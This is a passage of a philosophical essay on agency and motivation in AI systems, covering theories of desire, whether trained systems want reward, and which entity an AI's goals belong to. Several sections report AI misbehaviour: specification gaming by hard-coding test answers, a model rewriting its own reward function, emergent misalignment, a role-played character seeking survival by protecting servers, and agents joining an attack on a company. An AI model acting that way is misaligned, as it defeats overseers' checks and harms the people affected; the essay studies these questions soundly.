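Each list reflects the purpose it was made for. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) selects preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence because they appear most often in the literature, and offers them only as a starting point. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), about conversations with a human-like chatbot, uses intention, execution, adaptation and delimitation. Crook merged properties from five disciplines into eight dimensions, including embodiment, which Dung leaves out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) includes delegated authority, meaning the changes people permit a system to make, which an administrator can expand or restrict without altering the system's abilities.

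Profiles that include the same capacity may define it differently, as two reasonable rankings of efficacy show. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 a higher efficacy score than the Go program AlphaGo because ChatGPT influences what people think and do. Dung ranks plain language models below game-playing systems on efficacy because the language models need people to act for them.

Combining scores requires further choices. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score uses a grid to combine how much control a system has with the kind of environment it operates in. Slight control over a physical environment scores 3 out of 5, the same as full control over a simulated one. By that rule, a thermostat would score the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses.

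Dung's rule needs no weights, but it often can't rank two systems. If scores on $n$ dimensions varied independently and never tied, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems would score higher on every dimension would be $2\times(1/2)^n$. That is one in 16 for Dung's five dimensions and one in 128 for Crook's eight. Real capacities tend to be correlated, so the true chances are probably higher, but a profile with more dimensions will usually rank fewer pairs of systems. Anyone who must decide which systems a law covers will also have to set thresholds, as the AI Agent Index did, and this will bring back disputes about borderline systems.

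In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) objects that profiles show how much agency a system has but not what type. A company, for example, has legal agency because the law lets it sign contracts and answer for them in court. No amount of planning or efficacy would give a program legal agency, and a program could have legal agency without being a moral agent.

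### Do the capacities belong together?

A list of capacities doesn't explain why they are all capacities for *agency*. One could also score systems on weight, price and colour, but those scores together wouldn't describe any single property.

Chai and Railton answer that their seven capacities form a *functional kind*. Davoody Beni used the same term for agents but based it on a single ability, making counterfactual models of one's actions. Chai and Railton base it on how the capacities work together. A system uses its goals and its representation of its situation to form expectations about how valuable each possible action would be. It acts on those expectations, compares them with what happens and revises them. A robot vacuum cleaner that expected dust under the table and found none could update its map and clean elsewhere next time. The robot needs goals to make use of the map and feedback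 to improve it. This cycle also helps explain how agency could have evolved, since even a crude version would help an organism find food.

This answer is much better than saying that people have associated each item with agency before. But it makes the capacities less independent than they seem when we picture a system as a point in space. If agency consists of the whole cycle, a system that lacks one part may have no working cycle at all, rather than a low score, and we still have to ask which parts are essential. The answer also wouldn't justify the other lists, since underspecification, for example, is partly about how much a user leaves unsaid.

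In *Agency is not a natural kind*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a participant argues that a category that reflects the world should have a clear boundary or one property that all its members share to some degree, and that agency has neither. Dung tries to remain neutral on this. He defends his dimensions as useful, whether because they capture what agency really is or just because they help research. His neutrality has limits, though, because one of his requirements for a good account is that it shouldn't rule out artificial agents in advance. So even if his account meets his own standards, that is no evidence that such agents are possible.

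### Definitions inside the profile

Each dimension still needs a definition, and Dung takes his from the accounts that profiles were supposed to move beyond. He takes minimal goal-directedness from Dennett, planning from Butlin, and intentionality from the tradition of Davidson. Sebo's second level has the same problem. According to Facal, Hattiangadi told the symposium that current language models lack beliefs, desires and intentions, so she would deny that they have intentional agency, while someone who accepts Dennett's view might attribute it to them.

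Dung makes goal-directedness a precondition for the other dimensions, so changing its definition can change the whole profile. If we required, as Barandiaran and colleagues do, that a system's norms come from its own need to keep itself going, all four artificial examples would score zero on goal-directedness and therefore on every other dimension. The language model agent, for example, would score zero on efficacy even though it had just rewritten a large program.

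Chan and colleagues avoid the dispute over how to define a goal by asking only whether a system acts *as if* it had an objective. That is enough for judging whether an agent will delete files without asking. Sebo similarly advised the symposium to stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents and to look at the capacities that matter for the question at hand. But if the question is whether anything can go well or badly for the system itself, the answer depends on how a goal is defined, and scoring the other capacities more precisely won't help.

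## What would count as motivation in a machine

In the everyday sense, having a goal means wanting something, and most philosophical discussion of wanting starts from David Hume. Hume thought that belief alone never moves anyone to act, and wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". A mouse may believe there is cheese on the left, but that belief won't make it turn left unless it also wants cheese.

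Neil Sinhababu, who defends a strong version of this *Humean theory of motivation*, splits it into two claims. The first is that every action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but no other mental state. The second is that reasoning can change your desires only if it starts from a desire you already have. By the second claim, if a language model agent reasons its way to wanting to restore a deleted file, it must already have wanted something else, such as passing a test that uses the file.

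Humeans usually distinguish belief from desire by *direction of fit*. In an example from Anscombe, a belief is like a detective's list of what a shopper buys, which is supposed to match the basket, and a desire is like the shopper's own list, which the basket is supposed to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* entry (2009) explains that the literal meaning of this distinction is disputed. On a normative reading, the world *ought* to fit our desires, while on a causal reading, desires just tend to make the world fit them. The causal reading is easier to apply to machines, but even a thermostat satisfies it, because its sensor changes to match the room and its heater changes the room to match the dial.

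In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), Michael Smith used direction of fit to argue that motivation always includes a desire. Some of his opponents believe in *besires*, single states that fit the world as beliefs do and also move us as desires do. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith thought besires were incoherent because nothing can have both directions of fit at once. A good reply in the notes is that the two directions apply to different things. If you think racism is wrong, your belief should fit the fact that it is wrong, but you want there to be less racism. This leaves Smith with only the weaker argument that we can explain action without besires.

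DQN, the Atari-playing program, seems to have something like besires, because its value estimates both adjust to the rewards it gets and determine what it does. R-Max looks more Humean, because it keeps its table of where actions lead separate from its table of rewards. But it learns both tables from experience, so only the way its search uses the reward table makes those entries more like desires than beliefs.

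### Four theories of desire

The most widely held theory is that desires are dispositions to act. In Smith's version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. The belief condition excludes tics, such as a stutter, which a person is disposed to produce without wanting to. Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to this version. A tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault may get nervous and serve that way, without wanting to double fault.

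On this theory, the desire in a reinforcement learning system would be its policy together with whatever serves as its beliefs. The reward signal isn't part of the desire, so the game-playing program could still want to win after its training is over. It's doubtful whether a program that maps positions straight to moves has desires, since it may have no beliefs about what its moves lead to. Its play would then be more like a tic than an attempt to win. Writers on AI risk often use an even less demanding definition. In *Resources for Chapter 3* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI "wants" an outcome if the AI reliably steers the world towards it, regardless of what the AI feels, if anything.

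The action-based theory also implies that a system's stated preferences aren't enough to count as motivation. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, researchers told language models that writing a good essay would bring about an outcome the models had said they preferred, but the essays didn't improve.

Other philosophers think that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson defended this view partly by imagining creatures that can feel but can't act, which would still seem to want things. If he is right, nothing in an ordinary reinforcement learning system is a desire unless the system is conscious.

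Carolyn Morillo's version seems easier for a machine to satisfy. She identified pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system. Dopamine neurons behave much like the prediction error that DQN uses to adjust its estimates, so that error might count as the program's pleasure. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes. If rats can feel pleasure without reward learning, then finding reward learning in a program is weak evidence that the program feels pleasure.

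A third group connects desire with goodness. In the simplest version, wanting something is believing it is good. David Lewis offered a proof that this conflicts with standard decision theory, though several philosophers have proposed ways around the proof. Stampe and Graham Oddie instead held that the thing you want *appears* good to you, just as a face can look like Gorbachev's even if you don't believe it is his. One difficulty is that rats want to get away from cats but don't seem to represent anything as good. In a reinforcement learning system, the natural candidate for an appearance of goodness is a learned value estimate. Butlin has tried to determine whether such an estimate represents anything as good.

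Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire is the closest to reinforcement learning. He holds that to desire something for its own sake is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. On this view, wanting your father to be happy consists in your brain treating signs of his happiness as rewards. The desire normally affects your feelings and behaviour, but those effects aren't part of what it is. Oddly, a creature could therefore want sunny days even if it couldn't move or feel anything about the weather.

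In Schroeder's sense, a desire is a system's use of a representation to produce a reward signal, not the signal alone. In most artificial systems, that happens outside the trained network. In a game-playing system, for example, a few lines of the designer's code check whether the game is won and issue the reward. If anything wants to win in this sense, it is the network and that code together, and only during training.

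Schroeder restricted his theory to things wanted for their own sake. Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind*, proposes that to desire something is to unconsciously attribute either reward or expected value to it. Drinking coffee may be rewarding, while grinding the beans only has expected value because it leads to the coffee. Under Haas's theory, DQN can want both to take the key and to open the door that leads to it in the earlier example. DQN would also keep these desires after training, since its value estimates remain. This seems an improvement, because few people would say that a mouse stops wanting cheese once it has nothing left to learn about cheese.

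Some philosophers don't choose among these features and count anything that has enough of them as a desire. Butlin's view of language agents is similar. Slides from Sorbonne Université summarise it as the claim that a desire must play a much richer role than just representing a goal.

Applied to the five example systems, the theories give these verdicts.

| System | Disposition to act (Smith) | Disposition to pleasure | Appearance of goodness | Reward-based learning (Schroeder) |
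|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No: it has no beliefs about means | No | No | No |
| Mouse | Yes | Probably | Disputed | Yes |
| Game-playing program | If it has beliefs about its moves | No evidence | Perhaps, if it evaluates positions | No: its learning is over |
| Chat model, one answer | Briefly, at most | No evidence | Unclear | No |
| Language model agent | Yes, if its beliefs guide its steps | No evidence | Unclear | Only if it treats results as rewards and learns from them |

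### Representing something as good or bad

In the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, given at UMass Amherst's *Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* in May 2026, Butlin asked what an AI system would need, apart from consciousness, to have experiences that feel good or bad. Butlin started from the idea that such experiences represent things as good or bad, and proposed conditions for a state to represent things this way.

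For a state to evaluate something, it may have to be produced in a way that tracks how good or bad the thing is. It must also motivate an action that amounts to being for or against the thing, such as withdrawing from a rearing cobra or learning not to touch a bruise again. If past conditioning simply makes you turn left at a junction, no state of yours has evaluated the junction. Butlin also suggests, more tentatively, that the state should feed into further thinking rather than cause the action directly.

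Reward often fails to meet these conditions. In the usual kind of training, a network processes an input and produces an output, and the algorithm then adjusts the network's connections according to the reward. The reward arrives too late to affect how the network processed that input, so receiving a reward isn't how the network evaluates the input. Systems that take their past rewards as part of their input are different, because a reward can then influence what they do next without any change to their connections.

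Butlin's best candidate is the value network of the Go program AlphaGo. It estimates how good a possible future position is, which makes the program more or less likely to choose moves that lead there. It keeps doing this after training, when there are no rewards. DQN's estimates fit less well because they are the last step in the program's evaluation of its actions and aren't used in further reasoning. Butlin compares them to feelings of motivation.

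Philosophers disagree about whether a pleasant state is an evaluation of its object or a command like "more of this!". Carruthers, in *On Valence*, argues for evaluation, while Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, argue for commands. Butlin intends his conditions to hold on either view. He also considers the objection, familiar from the self-maintenance accounts, that nothing can be good or bad for a nonliving system. He answers that animals have good and bad experiences connected with reproduction, which doesn't maintain the animal, and that a machine could copy the internal processes behind those experiences. This reply is fair if experience depends only on internal processes, but many of his opponents deny that it does.

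*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, which Butlin supervised, provides some early evidence about language models. Probes trained on Gemma-3-27b's activity predicted which tasks it would choose, even when a prompt gave the model different preferences. Pushing the activity along the direction the probes found had a weak effect on the model's choices, so the activity seems to satisfy the output condition to a small extent. Butlin thinks this activity has more to do with the character the model is playing than with reinforcement learning.

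### Does a trained system want reward?

Sutton and Barto's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising expected total reward. Many people then assumed that a sufficiently capable system trained on reward would want reward. AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

Turner calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it would reliably rather get reward without finishing the task than finish the task without getting reward. He expected training to produce a different kind of system. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Just before each reward, the robot is processing information about trash and cans, so training strengthens its tendencies to recognise trash, pick it up and put it away. The robot need not think about the button at any point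 in this process. If it later works out what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button, and it would then leave trash on the floor.

The main argument that trained systems aim for reward is that training selects for high reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for spreading genes, yet most people don't aim to spread their genes. And if a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward.

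This shows that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce a system that wants reward, but I don't think it shows that such a system is unlikely. Redness would stop predicting reward as soon as the tasks varied, whereas wanting reward helps a system get reward in every task. Turner partly concedes this when he says that a broad mixture of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might strengthen thoughts about reward more consistently than thoughts about any one task.

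Whether a system aims at reward also depends on its type of algorithm. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner later narrowed his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. He accepts that AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, maximises reward by definition. R-Max is similar, because it will press the button if its table records that pressing gives reward. However, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that a system that plans ahead is generally trying to do something, but usually something other than maximising its reward signal, such as looking for keys because it has learned to value them.

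Turner has since revised his view of language models. He had argued that early in training a system has no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. That may be true of a robot trained from scratch, but a language model has already been trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. In a later essay, Turner drops the argument and says he now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one by itself.

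The later essay also separates wanting reward from *specification gaming*, which means finding an unintended way to score well. A model does this when it writes the expected test answers into its code instead of writing a working program. It might do so because it wants reward, because it wants the tests to pass, or out of habit. As evidence about whether models want reward, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model by stages into rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence about one older model and one way of seeking reward, but it doesn't cover a model that leaves the reward function alone and picks each action for the reward it will bring. Turner says nobody knows how to test for this reliably.

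Reward can also play a role in motivation without being the thing wanted. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that in people and animals, reward signals are evidence about how valuable things are. Light on the retina is evidence of how far away a tree is, but you perceive the tree's distance, not your retina. Similarly, a donut's pleasant taste is evidence that donuts are worth having, and other evidence, such as reading that it contains 600 calories, may make you want it less. An agent that treats reward this way has no reason to stimulate its own reward signal, since doing so would only give it misleading evidence.

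This fits how people reflect on their own cravings, but it is less clear what reward is evidence of. De Font-Reaulx says "basic value" is whatever quantity plays the right part in regulating motivation, and needn't correspond to anything in the world, so it is hard to say when a reward signal has misled someone. A designer could settle the matter for a machine by building it to treat each reward as a clue to a hidden quantity, such as what its user really wants. The machine would then learn from reward without having it as a goal.

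### Curiosity, empowerment and need

Some researchers have tried to build motivation into machines more directly, by rewarding them for something other than points in a task. Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on artificial curiosity in the early 1990s. In a well-known version by Deepak Pathak and colleagues from 2017, a program earns a bonus for being wrong about what happens next. Apart from a scaling factor, the bonus is

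$$r_t=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

where $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the program's description of the situation it finds and $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is its prediction of that description.

Suppose the description is one number for brightness. A robot mouse predicts 0.2 for a new tunnel and finds 0.8, so its reward is half the squared error, $\tfrac12\times0.6^2=0.18$. After a few visits it predicts 0.7 and gets only 0.005, so it does better to look elsewhere. But if one tunnel contains a screen that flickers at random between 0 and 1, the best prediction is 0.5, and the robot gets 0.125 on every visit. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead, which a random screen can't provide for long.

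The bonus is usually just a part of training that shapes behaviour, and a finished program may go on exploring without computing it. A program would have a better claim to a motive if it estimated how surprising each tunnel would be and chose its route by comparing these estimates, because they would work like AlphaGo's evaluations of positions. Even then, the flickering screen suggests that the program would want surprise rather than knowledge.

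*Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much control an agent has over what happens to it. It is the most information that the agent's action can carry about its next state:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Here $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the next state, $I$ is the information each gives about the other, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random in state $s$. If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different next states the agent can reach.

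A mouse in an open grid cell can move in four directions and reach four different cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it in place, so it can reach only three cells, including its own, and its empowerment is $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits. Against a single wall it still has 2 bits, because staying put is a fourth result. If the floor were so slippery that every move took it to a random cell, its empowerment would be zero.

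This number describes the mouse's situation, whether or not the mouse cares about having options. It can become a motive only if an agent estimates it for the places it could go and heads for those where it is higher. According to Facal, Clémence Bergerot told the 2026 symposium in Montreal that empowerment shifts attention from goals to control. We normally want control for the sake of other things. A mouse that sought only empowerment over its next move would avoid corners but have no particular reason to look for cheese.

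Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) started from bodily need. In their model, an animal has internal variables, such as blood sugar and water, each with an ideal level. Its *drive* $D$ is a measure of how far its internal state $H$ is from the ideal, and the reward for an outcome that changes that state by $K$ is the fall in drive:

$$D(H)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m},\qquad r=D(H)-D(H+K)$$

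where $h_i$ is the level of variable $i$, $h_i^*$ is its ideal level, and $m$ and $n$ are constants. With $m=n=2$, drive is ordinary straight-line distance. A mouse that lacks 3 units of food and 4 of water has a drive of $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. Cheese worth 3 units of food brings this down to 4, for a reward of 1. If the mouse has already eaten enough and lacks only the water, the same cheese takes its drive from 4 up to 5, for a reward of −1. Keramati and Gutkin showed that, as long as later rewards count for less, maximising total reward is equivalent to keeping the drive low over time.

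This comes closer to a motive than the curiosity bonus does, because a program that can sense its own deficits will act differently when it is "hungry", even after training ends. But a deficit isn't obviously a desire. Butlin argued in *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) that drives and desires affect action in different ways, as experiments on *incentive learning* show. In work by psychologists such as Bernard Balleine, rats that learned to press a lever for a food while full didn't immediately press more when they became hungry, unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. They had to learn how good the food was in that state before hunger made them want it more.

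In a machine built on the Keramati and Gutkin model, the drive would be the counterpart of hunger, and any desire would lie in what the machine had learned about the value of cheese when its food level is low. It is less certain that the machine would have a real need. An engineer could remove the drive by changing a stored number, much as someone can shut off the heating by turning a thermostat's dial. A drug can also suppress a mouse's appetite, but the mouse will still starve if it doesn't eat.

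## Which part of an AI system could be the agent or subject

The goals of a language model, if it has any, are harder to place than those of a mouse, which has a single body. Suppose Ana and Ben, in separate conversations, ask the same chat model what it would rather do with a badly written old program. The model tells Ana it would rather rewrite the program from scratch, and tells Ben it would rather patch it. One subject may have contradicted itself, two subjects may each have expressed a preference, or there may be no preference at all.

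The right description depends on what the subject is. There are at least six candidates, and what it takes to persist and to have a goal differs for each.

| Candidate | It is still the same subject as long as | Its goal would be |
|---|---|---|
| The stored weights, the numbers that training settled on | the numbers stay the same | whatever the model aims at in all its conversations |
| One running copy | the same hardware keeps running it | whatever the conversations on that hardware have in common |
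| One conversation | each answer takes up the conversation so far | whatever it keeps aiming at from one answer to the next |
| The character that the model speaks as | its values and manner stay recognisable | whatever that character tries to do wherever it appears |
| The model plus its tools and memory | the software keeps passing on its records | whatever the records and instructions keep steering it towards |
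| A group of copies working together | its organisation survives the loss of members | whatever the group settles on and holds its members to |

### Weights, machines and conversations

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether models have real beliefs and desires by introducing *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as coming from that desire, whether or not it has any mental states. Chalmers admits that this standard is easy to meet, in a passage quoted by Congdon (2025) in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-desire to cover the floor. Chalmers then asks which entity has the quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

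He rejects the weights as the agent or subject, for reasons that *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises. The weights define an abstract function, which does nothing until a machine runs it. They don't change during a conversation. And a model behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. Ana's and Ben's conversations are a mild example. If Ana had praised clean design and Ben had complained about a deadline, one could still make the two answers consistent by crediting the weights with a more general preference, such as agreeing with the user. This is similar to the steady goal of pleasing the user that Goldstein and Levinstein considered. But neither conversation alone could provide good evidence for such a preference.

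A particular machine running the model is a physical object, but data centres don't assign one machine to each conversation. A server might process Ana's and Ben's messages at the same moment, and would then hold both preferences at once. Ana's next message might go to a server in another state. A goal of the machine would have to be shared by all the conversations it processes, and there's little reason to expect such a goal to differ from a goal of the weights.

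The remaining candidates are defined by the conversation. A *virtual instance* is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on, much as a phone call remains the same call when it passes from one mast to the next. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, because some products switch models partway through a conversation, for instance to one that reasons for longer before it answers. A thread is a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation so far from the one before. Ana and Ben are then talking to two subjects, neither of which has contradicted itself. A thread can also split. If Ana asks for a second version of an answer and continues from both, each branch has an equal claim to be the subject she began with.

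The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists through a conversation with an AI system. A data centre in Vancouver may produce one answer and a data centre in Virginia the next, with only a written record to connect them, so he calls the apparent speaker an illusion. He compares this to a doctor taking over a patient with just the previous doctor's notes. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that two doctors have different memories and habits, whereas two running copies of one model are functional duplicates. A duplicate of the first doctor, with the same memories, would presumably continue where the first left off.

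Beckmann and Butlin argue that much more than a written record connects the steps. As a model processes each *token*, or piece of text, it stores lists of numbers that encode how it has interpreted that token, and later steps look these up. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers draw on every earlier token. Predicting the token after the first 100 therefore uses

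$$8\times 80\times 100=64{,}000$$

separate links, each carrying 128 numbers. They think this favours the virtual instance over the thread. A different model can't use the stored numbers and has to start again from the text.

Birch could answer that the same model would recompute the same numbers from the written record, so only the record and the weights still have to persist. That seems correct, but the comparison with the doctors still fails, because a new server can restore the old one's state from the record, while no doctor can restore a colleague's state of mind from notes.

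Congdon expects, though he hasn't tried it, that a text would still make sense if two companies' models alternated at every token. If each change of model brings a new subject, the conversation would contain a new one at every token, so Congdon concludes that threads exist, if at all, only on that scale. No subject that brief could pursue a repair, but the character would stay constant, and the text as a whole might consistently favour a repair.

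### The character a model plays

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known account of the characters that language models play. A model trained only to predict text will continue whatever text it receives. If the text introduces a helpful assistant, the model writes what such an assistant would write, because that is the most likely continuation. The paper calls the model, together with the software that draws words from it, a *simulator*, and the characters *simulacra*. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none of its own.

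On this account, a wish to patch Ben's program belongs to the assistant character, just as the wish to be king belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor playing him. An actor also has private aims, such as getting good reviews, but Shanahan and colleagues deny that anything similar lies behind the assistant. When users coax a model into making threats, they bring out another character from the enormous range in its training data, not the model's true self.

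An actor also knows the part in advance, whereas a model works it out as it goes along. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a game of 20 questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object. At the end it names one that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits, so it never had one in mind. The same check would be useful on Ana's conversation. If regenerating the answer gave "rewrite" about half the time, there would be no preference to attribute to any part of the system. If it nearly always gave "rewrite" for Ana and "patch" for Ben, something in each conversation would be determining the answer.

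A character's goals can also depend on what it takes itself to be. Suppose a user tells a model that it is under threat, and the model plays a character who wants to survive. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that this character might try to protect certain servers, the process that serves all current users, only its own conversation, or a saved state that someone could restore later. They don't find role play reassuring, because a character with access to email or a bank account can do the same damage as someone who really intends to do it.

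Their account concerns models trained only on prediction, and they say that reinforcement learning may blur the line between simulator and character. Companies now deliberately train a particular character. *Claude’s Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values the company intends its model Claude to have, though Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match them. If such training succeeded completely, the character's goals would appear in nearly every conversation, and there would be little point in attributing them to the character rather than the model.

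Keeling and Street go further and defend the view that characters have minds. They rely on Dennett's idea of a real pattern, and hold that a character has beliefs and desires if the best compact way to predict a conversation includes them. This doesn't require fictional people to have minds too. When Roberta plays a ruthless queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons, her friend Callum can predict her moves from what the queen wants. But he could predict them equally well from what Roberta wants, and this would also let him predict what she will do when they stop to argue about the rules.

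They argue that an assistant character has no Roberta behind it. They cite evidence that, outside the usual user-assistant format, trained models behave much like models trained only on prediction and show no coherent psychology. The character is also not just a projection by the user, like the personality a castaway gives a volleyball in the film *Cast Away*. Two users can predict whether a character will refuse a request and then check, but two castaways would have no reason to agree about what the ball wanted.

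Congdon objects to talk of beliefs here because a single prompt can reverse them. If Ana tells the model to play a villain, the villain may sneer at clean design. The assistant may be gone, or an obliging assistant may be playing the villain, as Roberta plays the queen. If the assistant is still there, it would drop the part when asked for something it would normally refuse. If nothing ever interrupts the villain, the system is better described as a model that plays whatever role the text calls for.

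Experiments have given mixed results on how consistently a trained character appears across contexts. Beckmann and Butlin describe *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gives it a broadly malicious character in unrelated conversations. Researchers have also found directions in a model's internal activity, called *persona vectors*, that correspond to character traits. But Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A preference that a model learned in training and shows in chat might therefore be missing when the same model edits files. In that case, it would be wrong to attribute the preference to the whole model and risky to rely on it.

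Even a stable character can vary in smaller ways. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) compared the values that Claude expressed in 300,000 real conversations on four scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigour. A difference on such a scale wouldn't by itself mean a different subject, since a bilingual person may be warmer in one language than in the other. A reversal in what the character was trying to achieve would be stronger evidence of a different subject.

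Beckmann and Butlin propose two candidates that combine characters with the earlier options. The first is a character within a single conversation, and the second is a character that a given model can produce in many conversations. If Ana and Ben both met the standard assistant, the first option still gives two subjects, each with one preference. The second gives one subject with opposite preferences, and the natural conclusion would be that this character has no settled view on whether to rewrite or patch.

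### Tools, memory and groups

A language model agent that spends hours repairing a program keeps notes, a list of tasks and a history of its edits. If the company replaced its model partway through, the new model could read the notes and finish the job. This makes the whole system a better candidate than the model alone for the owner of the goal of repairing the program. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about people in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries and trusts without question. They concluded that the notebook is part of his memory because it does for him what memory does for others.

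Memory can also turn two subjects into one. If Ana and Ben shared an assistant that saved its preferences, Ben's conversation would begin with a note that the assistant would rather rewrite old programs than patch them. If it then favoured patching, it would be changing its mind or failing to follow its own record. We still partly choose where to draw the agent's boundary, as with Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent. A notes file that the agent consults at every step is easy to count as part of it, but a public website that it visits once is not.

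Several copies of a model often work on one project. Ana's and Ben's copies don't form a group, since nothing passes between them. Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for group agency in *Group Agency* (2011). Like any other agent, a group needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it wants them to be, and the ability to act on both together. It also has to meet standards of rationality by keeping its attitudes reasonably accurate, consistent with each other and connected to what it does.

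Consistency is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose three copies must decide whether to rewrite a program. They agree that they should rewrite it only if the old design is beyond repair and there is time.

| | Beyond repair? | Time to rewrite? | Rewrite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy B | Yes | No | No |
| Copy C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each copy is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for rewriting and rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a consistent and complete set of group views if it accepts any consistent views from the members, treats all members equally, and settles every question in the same way from their answers to that question alone. The group could instead vote only on the two reasons and draw the conclusion from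 them. It would then decide to rewrite the program even though two of its three members would patch it.

List and Pettit take results like this to show that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members, so that the group is an agent in its own right. For a team of AI agents, the evidence would be a procedure that keeps the group's decisions consistent and corrects members that depart from them. For example, if copy B kept patching, the others would undo its edits, and if copy C crashed, a replacement would take over its part of the rewrite. Cooperation alone is weaker evidence, because many agents may act together just because each has the same goal, as may have happened when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. In such cases, attributing a separate goal to the group may explain nothing further.

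### Whether the subject has to be conscious

Some philosophers would reject most of these candidates because they think only a conscious subject can want something or act. John Searle gave perhaps the best argument for this in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). A desire represents its object in a particular way. Someone who has never heard of chemical formulas can want water without wanting H₂O, even though they are the same substance. Searle claimed that which of these a person wants depends on how things seem to the person, or would seem if the desire became conscious, and that behaviour and brain chemistry, described from outside, cannot settle it. On this view, a system that could never be conscious would have no definite desires, though we could describe its behaviour as if it did.

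The argument applies to the language model agent, whose edits might fit both a desire to repair the program and a desire to make the tests pass. Searle would say that in a person, the way the person thinks of the goal determines which desire it is. On this argument, if the agent isn't conscious, it has no such way of thinking of the goal, and the two desires are only two descriptions of the same edits.

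Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, reply that the difference between wanting water and wanting H₂O shows in behavior. A thirsty person who doesn't know that water is H₂O will leave a bottle labelled "H₂O" on the table. Likewise, breaking the link between repairing a program and passing the tests, as in the causal test of agency, would help show which of the two the agent wanted. What goes on inside the agent is also relevant, but the two conditions Goldstein and Levinstein set for beliefs and desires don't mention experience.

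People also seem to have desires they don't experience. You still want to finish your degree while in dreamless sleep, and you may realise only later that you spent a whole dinner trying to impress someone. Searle counted these as desires because they could become conscious. But your desire to impress shaped what you said at dinner before you noticed it, so its potential to become conscious seems to add nothing to the explanation of what you said. The functionalists have the better case on this point. They haven't shown that functional facts always determine a single desire, though some of them, like Dennett, don't think they need to.

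The disagreement matters most when nobody knows whether a system is conscious. If Searle is right, then however well people understand the language model agent's behaviour, they can't know whether it wants anything until they know whether it is, or could be, conscious. Functionalists can settle whether it has goals before they know whether it is conscious. According to Facal, Tegan Maharaj said at the 2026 symposium in Montreal that consciousness has no widely accepted computational equivalent and isn't required for the kinds of agency that matter in many questions of governance and safety. Many people who accept the functionalist account of desire would still want to know whether the agent feels anything before deciding whether failing would be bad for it.

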